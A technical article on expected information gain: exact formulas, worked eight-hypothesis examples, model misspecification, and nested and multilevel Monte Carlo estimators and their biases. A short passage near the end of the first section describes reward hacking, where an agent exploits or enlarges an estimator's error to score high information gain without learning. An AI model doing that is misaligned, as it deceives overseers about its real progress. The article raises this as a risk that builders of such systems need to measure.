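# Expected information gain in machine learning: exact computation, approximation, and the safety risks of approximation

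## What expected information gain measures and why a learning system would maximise it

Expected information gain (EIG) is how much an agent expects an action to reduce its uncertainty about a chosen unknown, averaged over the possible results. The agent may be a scientist choosing an experiment, a program choosing which images a person should label, or a language model choosing its next question. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty from the theory of communication and applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. EIG has since become the usual objective in Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics that uses the experimenter's own probabilities to choose experiments. Nobody can compute EIG exactly outside special cases, so a system that maximises it is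 nearly always maximising an estimate.

### Beliefs, results and uncertainty

Write θ for the unknown. An agent's beliefs about θ are the probabilities it gives to the possible values, and its beliefs before an experiment are the prior, p(θ). The experiment, question or action under consideration is the design, ξ, and its result is y. The likelihood, p(y | θ, ξ), is the probability of a result if a given hypothesis is true. Averaging the likelihood over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior probability, gives the marginal likelihood, p(y | ξ), which is how probable the agent thinks the result is overall. Bayes' rule combines these into the posterior, the agent's beliefs after the result:

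$$p(\theta \mid y, \xi) = \frac{p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}$$

For example, an agent is trying to find out which of eight hypotheses, numbered 1 to 8, is true. It gives each a probability of 1/8 and can ask one of three questions.

- Question A is whether the true hypothesis lies among 1 to 4. The answer is always correct.
- Question B is the same question, put to a source that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
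- Question C is a fair coin flip that has nothing to do with the hypotheses.

A "yes" to question A rules out hypotheses 5 to 8 and raises the probability of each of the others to 0.25. A "yes" to question B raises the probability of each of the first four to 0.225 and lowers that of each of the last four to 0.025. The coin leaves all eight probabilities unchanged.

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain each of these states is. For a set of probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is zero when one hypothesis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of reliable yes-or-no questions needed to find the true one by halving. The entropy is 2 bits after an answer to A and 2.469 bits after an answer to B.

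### Two equal forms

The EIG of a design is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy the agent expects to be left with, averaged over the results it might see:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y,\xi)]\big]$$

The expected information gain is 3 − 2 = 1 bit for A, 3 − 2.469 = 0.531 bits for B, and 3 − 3 = 0 bits for C.

The same number comes out of a calculation that never touches the posterior. Rearranged, Bayes' rule makes the ratio of posterior to prior, p(θ | y, ξ) / p(θ), equal to the ratio of likelihood to marginal likelihood, p(y | θ, ξ) / p(y | ξ). Take the logarithm of both ratios and average over every pair of hypothesis and result. The left side becomes the expected drop in entropy about θ. The right side becomes the entropy of the result minus the average entropy of the result once θ is known:

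$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(y\mid\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y \mid \theta,\xi)]\big]$$

| Question | Entropy of the result | Average entropy of the result given the hypothesis | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reliable answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, wrong 10% of the time | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| C, coin flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the unknown and the result. The second form is often more practical. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses it because entropies over a few possible labels are easy to compute, whereas a model may have thousands of parameters, or infinitely many. The paper named the objective Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it is large when each setting of the model's parameters gives a confident answer but those answers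 differ, leaving the model as a whole unsure.

### Ignorance and noise

An agent that considers only how unpredictable the result is cannot distinguish the three questions, because each result has one bit of entropy. The subtraction in the second form distinguishes them. Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty that more data would remove epistemic, and randomness that no data removes aleatoric. In these terms, the one bit of uncertainty is all epistemic for A, all aleatoric for the coin, and split for B into 0.531 bits of epistemic and 0.469 bits of aleatoric uncertainty.

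Leaving out the noise term does not change the ranking of designs when every design is equally noisy, because the term is then a constant. In classification, however, the noise varies from input to input. Houlsby and colleagues point to demonstrations in which maximum entropy sampling, a rule that leaves out the term, kept selecting points near the boundary between two classes or in regions where the labels were noisy. Exploring agents built on neural networks face a similar problem. Human answers are noisy too. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), a method for choosing which questions about cause and effect to put to an expert, subtracts the expert's inconsistency, so a pair of variables scores highly only when rival causal models make confident and conflicting predictions about it.

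Foster (2021), in *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design*, notes that the split between ignorance and noise depends on the model, because a more powerful model may explain variation that a simpler one counts as noise. If the source in question B gave its wrong answers in a regular pattern, an agent able to represent the pattern could learn it, and part of the 0.469 bits counted as noise would turn out to be ignorance.

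*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that BALD, computed from limited data, only estimates how much predictive uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and that the estimate can be badly off. Consider a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The agent's uncertainty about the next flip is 0.811 bits. On average, 0.5 bits of this is noise, and BALD is the remaining 0.311 bits, which is attributed to not knowing which coin it is. After a thousand flips the agent will know. If the coin is two-headed, all 0.811 bits of uncertainty disappear, but if it is fair, the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. The estimate of 0.311 bits is therefore correct on average over the agent's beliefs but wrong for either coin. Bickford Smith and colleagues still find BALD useful for choosing data, mostly as an approximate measure of how much the next few observations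 will reduce uncertainty about the parameters.

### Gain expected and gain realised

An EIG is a forecast, which *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes as a potential gain according to the agent's own simulator of results. The realised information gain is the change in belief that follows a particular result. Two common measures of it are the drop in entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q log₂(q/p), which measures how far the posterior q has moved from the prior p. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the beliefs have not changed.

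When the agent starts with even odds, the two measures agree, and an answer to question B gives 0.531 bits on either. They differ once the odds are no longer even. Suppose that the agent asks B, hears "yes", and asks again, and that the source's errors are independent.

| Second answer | Probability | Drop in entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" again | 0.82 | 0.374 | 0.096 |
| "No" | 0.18 | −0.531 | 0.737 |
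| Average | | 0.211 | 0.211 |

The contradictory answer returns the agent to a probability of 1/8 for every possibility. Its entropy has risen, but measured by divergence it has learned far more than it would have from a second "yes". The two measures can also disagree outside noisy yes-or-no questions. *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition* (Crupi, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which a result moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. Entropy rises by about half a bit, while the divergence is a positive 0.45 bits. Divergence can also exceed the maximum possible entropy of the unknown. *Ranking the Impact of Different Tests on a Hypothesis*, which scores test results by divergence, includes a yes-or-no unknown whose probabilities change from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is nearly 2 bits, although a yes-or-no unknown can have at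 most 1 bit of entropy.

The drop in entropy and the divergence have the same average, so the choice between them makes no difference for planning. It matters a lot if an agent receives a reward for each result as it comes in. After a "yes" and then a "no" to question B, the drops in entropy cancel to zero, which seems right for an agent that is back where it began, but the divergences add up to 1.268 bits.

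Lindley knew that a single result could leave an experimenter less sure than before, but he proved that the average information gain over possible results is never negative. *A Note About Negative Information* (Gureckis, 2021) explains that this guarantee holds when the average uses the agent's own probabilities for the results. If those probabilities match the world poorly, the average gain over the results that actually occur can be negative.

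Suppose that the source behind question B is flipping a coin, but the agent still thinks it is right 90% of the time. The agent computes an EIG of 0.531 bits, and its entropy falls by 0.531 bits after the answer. Half the time, though, it becomes confident in the wrong half of the hypotheses, and the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth falls by 0.737 bits on average over both outcomes. The error comes from the agent's model of the source, since it computed the EIG exactly. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), MacKay named the assumption that the hypothesis space is correct as perhaps the main weakness of such criteria for active learning. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, regard dependence on a model as arguably unavoidable when reasoning about data not yet gathered, and concede that heuristics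 can do better when nobody can build an accurate model.

### Why maximise it

The best argument for EIG starts from forecasting. A forecaster states probabilities for θ, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. This scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that the forecaster can expect the highest score only by stating its real beliefs. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives EIG from this set-up as the improvement in score that the forecaster expects from seeing the result of an experiment. An agent that maximises EIG therefore chooses the experiment after which it expects to forecast best.

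EIG also adds up over a sequence of experiments. Asking B twice gives 0.531 + 0.211 = 0.742 bits, still less than asking A once, and three reliable halving questions give the full 3 bits. Renaming or rescaling the unknown doesn't change its EIG, but it can change some older criteria based on the variance of estimates. EIG can be calculated without specifying what the knowledge is for, which Houlsby and colleagues count as an advantage when the eventual task is unknown or one model has to serve several tasks.

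EIG does not account for how the information will be used, which is a weakness when the task is known. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision at hand and the loss from getting it wrong. Someone who must state a single number and is judged by squared error should reduce variance, while someone judged by the logarithmic score should reduce entropy. EIG also depends heavily on which unknown the designer picks. In the running example, suppose we only need to know whether the true hypothesis has an odd number. Question A gives a full bit about the hypothesis but no information about whether its number is odd, since two of the first four numbers are odd and two are even. For machine learning, *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* similarly replaces information about a model's parameters with information about its predictions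 on the inputs where people will use it.

EIG is widely used despite these reservations. Foster lists experimenters who have used it to choose which neurons to stimulate, to schedule observations of a star with an orbiting planet, and to run psychology trials that adapt to each participant. Active learners, programs that choose their own training examples, use it to decide which labels to request. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, it can steer exploration towards what the agent does not yet know. EIG has recently been applied to language models too. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested language-model agents at Twenty Questions, with animals as the hypotheses and any yes-or-no question as a possible design. They point out that an agent computes EIG from its current beliefs, so a faulty update after one answer can lead it to choose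 a worse next question.

### When the agent maximises an estimate

The eight-hypothesis example can be computed by hand. In larger models, exact computation is usually infeasible because the marginal likelihood requires an average over every hypothesis for every possible result. The agent then uses an estimator and picks the design with the highest estimated value. Suppose the estimator understates the noise in question C, the coin flip, and assigns it 0.6 bits. The agent will choose the coin over question B, and as long as the error persists, it will keep flipping the coin and learn nothing, even though the estimated information gain stays high.

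This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. An agent can do this by accident when the estimator has a fixed flaw. The problem is more serious when there is an exploitable incentive, meaning that the agent scores higher by enlarging the estimator's error than by learning. An agent that could find or make increasingly misleading coins would have such an incentive.

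Anyone who builds or evaluates a learning system that maximises expected information gain needs to know how large its estimator's errors are and whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. They also need to know when those errors give the agent an incentive to exploit them instead of learning, because some safety proposals rely on an agent's incentive to learn.

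## When it can be computed exactly

Expected information gain can be computed exactly when every hypothesis and every result can be listed, or when the probabilities belong to a family with a known formula for it. Exact computation leaves an agent no estimation error to exploit, so it makes sense to check first whether a learning system needs an estimator.

### Listing every hypothesis and result

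Suppose that there are finitely many hypotheses and results. For each design, a program finds the marginal likelihood of every result and then adds up one term for every pair of hypothesis and result:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \sum_{\theta}\sum_{y} p(\theta)\, p(y\mid\theta,\xi)\, \log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}{p(y\mid\xi)}$$

For question B, each hypothesis contributes one eighth of 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), and the total is the familiar 0.531 bits.

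The number of terms to compute is the number of hypotheses times the number of results times the number of designs. The running example has 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 terms. An agent with 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 yes-or-no questions must compute 20 million, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.

### Formulas

The best-known formula covers linear models with Gaussian noise. The data are a linear function of the unknown parameters plus noise, y = Gθ + ε, where the design determines the matrix G. The prior and the noise both follow the normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the experimenter knows how widely each is spread. The posterior is then Gaussian too, and Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, a survey of the field, give the EIG as

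$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\det\Gamma_{\text{prior}}}{\det\Gamma_{\text{post}}(\xi)}$$

Here Γ is a covariance matrix, whose determinant grows with the size of the region where the parameters plausibly lie. For one parameter measured directly, the formula simplifies to ½ log₂(1 + prior variance / noise variance). If the prior variance is three times the noise variance, the EIG is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, the same as for question A. Each repeated measurement adds less information, so it takes 5 measurements to reach 2 bits and 21 to reach 3.

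The formula does not depend on the result y, because y shifts the centre of the posterior without changing its spread. The experimenter therefore knows in advance exactly how far the entropy will fall. Maximising EIG here means minimising the determinant of the posterior covariance, which statisticians call Bayesian D-optimal design. *cvxoptdes* (2026), which describes an R package, uses this equivalence for active learning with linear regression.

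The formula assumes a known noise level. Huan and colleagues note that the criterion generally changes if the noise variance is also unknown. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) adds that no closed form exists without further assumptions about the prior and how the data depend on the unknown.

Some other models have convenient formulas because the prior and likelihood are conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior and an update only changes a few numbers. Beta priors are conjugate for yes-or-no results, Dirichlet priors for results in several categories, and gamma priors for Poisson counts. Suppose a new treatment succeeds with an unknown probability, and the experimenter's prior is uniform, which is a beta distribution. Success and failure are then equally likely, so the result has an entropy of 1 bit. Its average entropy once the success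 rate is known is 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.721 bits, so the expected information gain from treating one patient is 0.279 bits. After nine successes and nine failures, the next result is just as unpredictable, but its expected information gain is only 0.035 bits.

Even with a conjugate prior, the expected information gain sometimes can't be computed exactly. When the data are counts with no upper limit, for example, the posterior has a formula, but the average over possible results is an infinite sum that a program must cut off.

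Two easy cases can also combine into one that has no formula. Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, considers a finite list of explanations for why a machine-learning model improved and a finite list of follow-up experiments, each with a numerical result and Gaussian noise. The marginal likelihood is a mixture of bell curves, whose entropy has no closed form. The entropy is a one-dimensional integral, though, so a program can approximate it closely by evaluating the integrand at a few well-chosen points. Guo generated 1,000 problems with five explanations and ten experiments. Using six points per curve gave the same best experiment as using fifty in 99.7% of the problems, and no score was off by more than 0.002 nats, or about 0.003 bits. With 100 explanations and 200 experiments, scoring all the experiments takes 12 million evaluations of a bell curve, which Guo's program did in 58 milliseconds.

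### What stops exact computation

In other cases, the marginal likelihood, p(y | ξ), makes the EIG hard to compute. The EIG is the average of log p(y | θ, ξ) − log p(y | ξ) over hypotheses and results. A program can simulate a hypothesis and a result and evaluate the first term directly. The second term is the logarithm of another average, taken over all the hypotheses, which the program must recompute for every result. Rainforth and colleagues therefore call the EIG doubly intractable.

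Moving the logarithm inside the average gives the wrong value. The marginal likelihood of a "yes" to question B is 0.5, and its logarithm is −1, but the average of log₂ 0.9 and log₂ 0.1 is −1.737. An agent that used −1.737 instead of −1 would calculate an EIG of 1.268 bits, but a yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 bit.

The amount of computation the inner average requires depends on the number of possible results. If there are two, the program needs only two marginal likelihoods, and Rainforth and colleagues recommend listing the results even when there are too many hypotheses to list. A result made up of twenty yes-or-no readings has more than a million possible values, and a continuous result has infinitely many.

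When hypotheses are continuous, each average becomes an integral. A grid with 100 points per parameter has a million points for three parameters and 10²⁰ for ten. In *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design*, de Montella and Sager (2026) study systems that change over time, such as chemical reactions, and find that standard grids quickly become impractical as unknown parameters are added. They also note that many practical problems, such as deciding when to take blood samples in a drug study, have few unknown parameters.

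Sometimes the likelihood can't be evaluated. A program that simulates an epidemic may produce realistic case counts without any way to calculate how probable a particular count was. The distribution of simulated pairs of hypothesis and result still determines the EIG, but neither term inside the average can be calculated directly. A similar problem can arise in a model with an explicit likelihood if the agent cares about only some of its parameters. Huan and colleagues show that the first term then also requires an average over the other parameters.

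The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. With 100 designs and 2 results, each step multiplies it by 200, so five steps give 200⁵ = 3.2 × 10¹¹ histories. If the results are independent given the hypothesis, their order does not affect the agent's final beliefs, so histories that differ only in order can be merged, but this still leaves about 2.8 billion.

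Agents have traditionally avoided this computation by maximising the EIG of the next step only, but this can lead them to choose badly even if every step is exact. Suppose the agent in the running example only wants to know whether the true hypothesis is one of 1, 2, 7 and 8. Question A gives no information about this, because the group contains two of the first four hypotheses and two of the last four. Question D, which reliably reveals whether the true hypothesis is one of 1, 2, 5 and 6, also gives no information on its own. Together, the answers to A and D determine whether the true hypothesis is in the group, which is a full bit of information. An agent that looks one step ahead would choose any question worth 0.01 bits over either. Planning is easier in linear-Gaussian models because results never affect the spread of the posterior, so a plan fixed in advance does as well as one that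 adapts.

### A benchmark with results on a grid

Simplifying the results can make exact computation possible. *Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this to score the experiments that language models propose. In its simulated research problems, a neural network with six new components has improved on some datasets, and the language model must propose an experiment to find out which mechanism was responsible. An experiment removes one or more components and repeats the training with 2 to 12 random seeds, so there are 693 possible designs.

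The result of removing a component can take only five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each mechanism predicts either 0 or 1, and the probability of the other values falls off along a bell curve that narrows as the number of seeds grows. Removing all six components can give 5⁶ = 15,625 joint results. The 693 designs together have about half a million, few enough to sum over for each of the 30 problems. A separate computation of 120 cases differed from the benchmark's values by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸.

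Exact values let Arxidin and colleagues compare each proposal with the best one the budget allowed. A DeepSeek model reached 77% of the best possible information per unit of cost when it had to specify the whole experiment, but only 13% when it named an action and a fixed rule filled in the details. Picking a random design within the budget would have scored 44%.

However, the grid changes the quantity being computed. For example, if two equally likely mechanisms disagree about the effect of removing one component, an experiment with five seeds has an expected information gain of 0.184 bits on the grid. An unrounded Gaussian measurement with the same centres and spread would have a gain of 0.426 bits. Most of the loss comes from the ends of the scale, because the grid has no values below 0 or above 1, where a reading would separate the two mechanisms most clearly.

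The benchmark also assumes that no mechanism can predict a partial effect and that the results for different components are independent given the mechanism. Its priors and costs are assumed too, and nobody ran the proposed experiments. On a separate set of 60 scenarios, the ratio of information to cost agreed with rankings by 18 people, with an average within-scenario correlation of 0.73. However, the participants self-reported their research experience, and 12 of them finished in under ten minutes.

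### Exact for a given model

The EIG an agent computes for a design can be wrong in two ways. Computational error is the difference between the computed value and the true EIG under the agent's model. Model error is the difference between the EIG under that model and how much the agent would actually learn from the experiment. More computation reduces only the computational error. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* points out that EIG depends on the likelihood twice, to predict the results and to work out what the agent would conclude from them. A wrong likelihood therefore distorts both.

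Guo's tests separate the two errors. The numerical error was tiny, as described above. An agent that maximised EIG, given accurate forecasts of what each explanation implied, identified the right one of five explanations every time after four experiments. Guo then added random errors to the forecasts. When these were about twice as large as the measurement noise the agent assumed, the agent was right 94% of the time. When they were more than four times as large, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that chose experiments at random.

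In those tests, the candidate explanations at least included the true one. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) calls a model misspecified if no value of its parameters can reproduce the true output.

Suppose each of the eight hypotheses names one component of a machine as the broken part, but the fault is in a cable that nobody listed. Question A asks whether the broken part is among components 1 to 4. Question E asks whether it is any of the eight components, and its answer is also always correct. All eight hypotheses predict a "yes" to E, so its exact EIG is zero, the same as for the coin flip. A second agent, by comparison, would include the cable as a ninth hypothesis and give all nine equal probability.

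| Question | EIG with eight hypotheses | EIG with nine hypotheses | Second agent's gain in log₂ probability of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, among components 1 to 4 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.848 |
| E, any of the eight components | 0 | 0.503 | 3.170 |
| C, coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since the fault is in the cable, E is the better question. It would make the second agent certain of the truth, while A would raise the cable's probability only from 1/9 to 1/5. The first agent computes its EIG exactly but ranks E last, tied with the coin.

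The second agent would also ask A first, because it thinks the cable is unlikely to be at fault. If it then asks about components 5 and 6 together, and then about component 7, all three answers are "no", and only component 8 and the cable remain as possible faults. It now expects to gain one full bit from question E. The first agent, given the same three answers, calculates that it has gained 3 bits, becomes certain that component 8 is broken, and expects to learn nothing from any further question.

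Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for continuous data in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*. Their agent can run either of two experiments. According to its model, the result of the first depends on θ, and the second gives noise centred on zero whatever θ is. In reality, that noise is centred on a different value. The second experiment's EIG is still exactly zero, so an agent that maximises information about θ one step at a time never runs it and never discovers the mistake.

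Ma and colleagues built a program that proposes a change to the model together with an experiment to test whether the change is necessary. It adopts a change only after the data have ruled out the current model. On 400 simulated systems, it recovered the right mechanism 89.5% of the time, against 57.75% for a rule that chose experiments on which the existing candidates disagreed. In another 200 systems, no change available to the program could express the true mechanism. The program detected this in 88% of them and supported a wrong model in 5.5%. Another response to model error is to use robust objectives, which rank designs by how well they would perform if the model were somewhat wrong. The version in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* would still not make E worth asking, because it cannot account for a result to which the agent's model gives zero probability.

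Adding hypotheses makes it less likely that the truth is missing, but makes the EIG harder to compute. The extreme case is a universal Bayesian agent, whose hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. Its EIG is well defined but not computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a program can get arbitrarily close to the agent's best plan by repeatedly revising its answer, but there is no general way to tell when the answer is close enough.

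### Telling which case applies

Someone who builds or judges a learning system can find out whether exact computation is possible by asking these questions in order.

1. Can a program calculate the probability of a given result under a given hypothesis? If it can only simulate results, the system needs an estimator.
2. Is the model linear, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise of known size, or does it have another conjugate form? If so, use the formula, and add up any sum over results that remains.
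3. Are the hypotheses and results finite? Multiply their numbers by the number of designs, or by the number of histories if the agent plans ahead. At the speed of Guo's program, a billion terms take about five seconds.
4. Do the hypotheses and results involve only two or three continuous quantities in all? Integrate numerically, then repeat with a finer grid. If the values barely move and the ranking of designs stays the same, the computational error is small enough to ignore.
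5. If none of these works, the system needs an estimator. Sampling is the usual choice when the likelihood is available.

Whatever the answer, it is also worth looking for experiments like question E, where every hypothesis predicts the same result. An agent that maximises EIG has no reason to choose these experiments, so someone else has to decide to run them.

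## Estimating it by sampling when outcome probabilities are known

If a program can calculate the probability of a result under any one hypothesis, but there are too many hypotheses to go through, it can average over a random sample of them. The standard method is nested Monte Carlo, which puts one sampling loop inside another. Its estimates are too high on average, by different amounts for different designs, so an agent that compares designs can choose the wrong one.

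### Nested Monte Carlo

To estimate the EIG of a design ξ, the program repeats four steps N times.

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior and simulate a result from it.
2. Calculate the likelihood of that result under that hypothesis.
3. Draw M fresh hypotheses from the prior, calculate the likelihood of the same result under each, and average the M values. This inner average stands in for the marginal likelihood.
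4. Subtract the logarithm of the inner average from the logarithm of the likelihood in step 2.

The estimate is the average of the N differences:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(\xi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p(y_n\mid\theta_{n,0},\xi) - \log_2\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y_n\mid\theta_{n,m},\xi)\right)\right]$$

Suppose the source correctly answers "yes" to question B, so the likelihood in step 2 is 0.9. If the program then draws ten hypotheses and six of them lie among 1 to 4, the inner average is 0.58, although the true marginal likelihood is 0.5. The difference in step 4 is then 0.634 bits instead of 0.848. Another ten hypotheses would give a different error, but these errors do not cancel over many repetitions.

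### Why the estimate is too high

The inner average has the right mean, but its logarithm is too low on average. With two inner samples and a "yes" to question B, the inner average is 0.9 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half the time and 0.1 a quarter of the time. The mean of these is 0.5, which is correct. The mean of their logarithms is −1.368, while the logarithm of 0.5 is −1. Step 4 subtracts the logarithm, so the estimate is 0.368 bits too high on average.

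By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that the bias exists for every finite M, however large N is. It disappears only if the inner average has no randomness.

The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Write the inner average as p(y | ξ)(1 + δ), where δ is its relative error. This error averages zero, and its variance is V(y)/M, where V(y) is the variance of the likelihood across hypotheses divided by the square of the marginal likelihood. For small δ, ln(1 + δ) is about δ − δ²/2, which averages −V(y)/2M. Averaging over results and converting to bits gives

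$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{1}{2M\ln 2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\left[p(y\mid\theta,\xi)\right]}{p(y\mid\xi)^2}\right]$$

For question B the likelihood is 0.9 or 0.1, with a variance of 0.16, so V is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 and the bias is about 0.46/M bits. At M = 10 the formula gives a bias of 0.046 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.051. For question C, the coin flip, each result has the same probability under every hypothesis, so V is zero and every run returns exactly 0 bits. Nested Monte Carlo therefore estimates zero information gain for pure noise, as long as the model represents it as noise.

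The bias is large for designs where the hypotheses disagree strongly about the result, especially when one result is rare and only a few hypotheses predict it. Suppose question F asks whether hypothesis 1 is true, and the source that answers it is wrong 1% of the time.

| Question | True EIG | Average estimate, M = 10 | Average estimate, M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, among 1 to 4, wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.582 | 0.536 |
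| F, number 1, wrong 1% of the time | 0.483 | 0.597 | 0.490 |
| C, coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten inner samples, F looks better than B, and increasing N only makes the program produce this wrong order more consistently. The error comes from the "yes" answers, which should occur 13% of the time. About a quarter of the sets of ten hypotheses do not include number 1. For those sets, the inner average gives "yes" a probability of 1%, so the answer looks far more surprising and informative than it is.

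A worse problem is that the estimate can be infinite when a question is perfectly reliable. For question A, each inner sample has a likelihood of 1 or 0, and if all ten are 0, the program takes the logarithm of zero. This happens on average once in 1,024 repetitions, so a run with N = 1,000 has a 62% chance of failing. Very precise measurements can cause the same failure, because computers round extremely small likelihoods to zero.

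A common remedy is importance sampling. The program draws the inner hypotheses from a distribution concentrated on those the result makes plausible, and reweights each likelihood to compensate. If that distribution were exactly the posterior, every reweighted value would equal the marginal likelihood and one sample would be enough. In practice the program approximates the posterior, for example with a bell curve fitted around the most probable hypothesis or a distribution learned by a neural network.

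### What accuracy costs

Random error from the outer loop shrinks as N grows, and the bias shrinks as M grows. Rainforth and colleagues show that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/N + 1/M². The estimate takes about T = N × M likelihood evaluations, and for large T the error is smallest when N is proportional to M². The mean squared error then falls in proportion to T^(−2/3), so the typical error falls in proportion to T^(−1/3). With ordinary Monte Carlo, which has no inner loop, the typical error falls in proportion to T^(−1/2). Making the typical error ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as much computation with nested Monte Carlo and 100 times as much without nesting.

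For question B, the best split of a million likelihood evaluations is about 78 inner samples for each of 12,900 outer samples, which gives a typical error of 0.010 bits. Reducing the error to 0.001 bits takes a billion evaluations. Using 10 inner samples for each of 100,000 outer samples also takes a million evaluations, but it gives an estimate close to 0.582 bits every time, an error five times larger than with the best split.

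The N ∝ M² rule applies to large budgets. On a test problem with a known answer, Rainforth and colleagues found that smaller budgets need relatively more inner samples. With 1,000 evaluations, the best split was about equal numbers of outer and inner samples. With ten million, it was about 16,000 outer and 630 inner samples, whereas N = M² would give about 46,000 and 215. Their proof also assumes that the function applied to the inner average has bounded slope. The logarithm meets this condition only if the inner average stays away from zero, and Question A shows what can happen when it doesn't.

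When there are few enough possible results to list, the program needs no inner loop, because it can use the same N sampled hypotheses to estimate both entropies in the second form of the EIG. The mean squared error then falls as 1/N, where N is the total number of samples. This estimator is also biased, but in the opposite direction, because an entropy computed from noisy probabilities is too low on average. For question B, the estimate is too low by about 0.46/N bits on average, or 0.0005 bits with 1,000 hypotheses.

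### Multilevel Monte Carlo

When there are too many possible results to list, multilevel Monte Carlo can recover most of the lost efficiency. The method in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto, 2018) starts from a crude estimate with one inner sample and adds corrections for using two, four, eight and so on. For question B, the average estimates with one, two, four and eight inner samples are 1.268, 0.899, 0.686 and 0.597 bits, so the corrections lower the estimate by 0.37, 0.21 and 0.09 bits.

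The program estimates each correction separately. At each level it draws a set of inner samples, splits it into halves, and compares the logarithm of the whole set's average with the mean of the logarithms of the two halves' averages. Because both sides use the same samples, most of the randomness cancels. In most of the tests by Goda and colleagues, the variance of the correction fell almost fourfold with each level, while the computation it required only doubled. The program can therefore run nearly all its repetitions at the levels that need the least computation.

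The computation needed to reach a typical error of ε then grows as 1/ε², as in ordinary Monte Carlo, instead of 1/ε³. To reach an error of 0.0005 nats, nested Monte Carlo would have needed more than 380 times as much computation on a linear-Gaussian problem with a known answer, more than 50 times as much when the experiment was repeated ten times, and about 30 times as much on a model of drug concentration in the blood. Goda and colleagues calculated the computation for nested Monte Carlo from its measured variance and did not run it to that accuracy. Both methods used importance sampling in these tests.

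Multilevel Monte Carlo still has the bias of a nested estimate with as many inner samples as its highest level. The program estimates this bias from the size of the last correction and adds levels until the bias is small enough, which is practical because extra levels take little compute. The rate also depends on conditions that rule out extreme ratios of likelihood to marginal likelihood. Question A violates these conditions because some hypotheses give its answer zero probability.

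A randomised version can remove the bias entirely. The program picks a level at random, computes that level's correction, and divides it by the probability of having picked that level. On average, the result equals the sum of the infinite series of corrections. *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (2020) applies the idea to the gradient of the EIG, which is the direction of change in the design that raises the EIG fastest. An agent can use these unbiased gradient estimates to improve an adjustable design, such as the timing of a measurement, without computing the EIG itself.

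### Reusing samples

In many applications the expensive step is running a simulation for each new hypothesis. Nested Monte Carlo needs a simulation for every inner sample. A cheaper estimator draws N hypotheses once and uses all of them in every inner average:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}_{\text{reuse}}(\xi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p(y_n\mid\theta_n,\xi) - \log_2\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p(y_n\mid\theta_j,\xi)\right)\right]$$

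The inner average now includes the hypothesis that produced the result. That hypothesis usually gives the result a high likelihood, so the inner average is too high and the estimate is too low. Ao and Li (2024), in *On Estimating the Gradient of the Expected Information Gain*, prove that the estimate is below the true EIG on average for every N, and that its average never falls as N grows.

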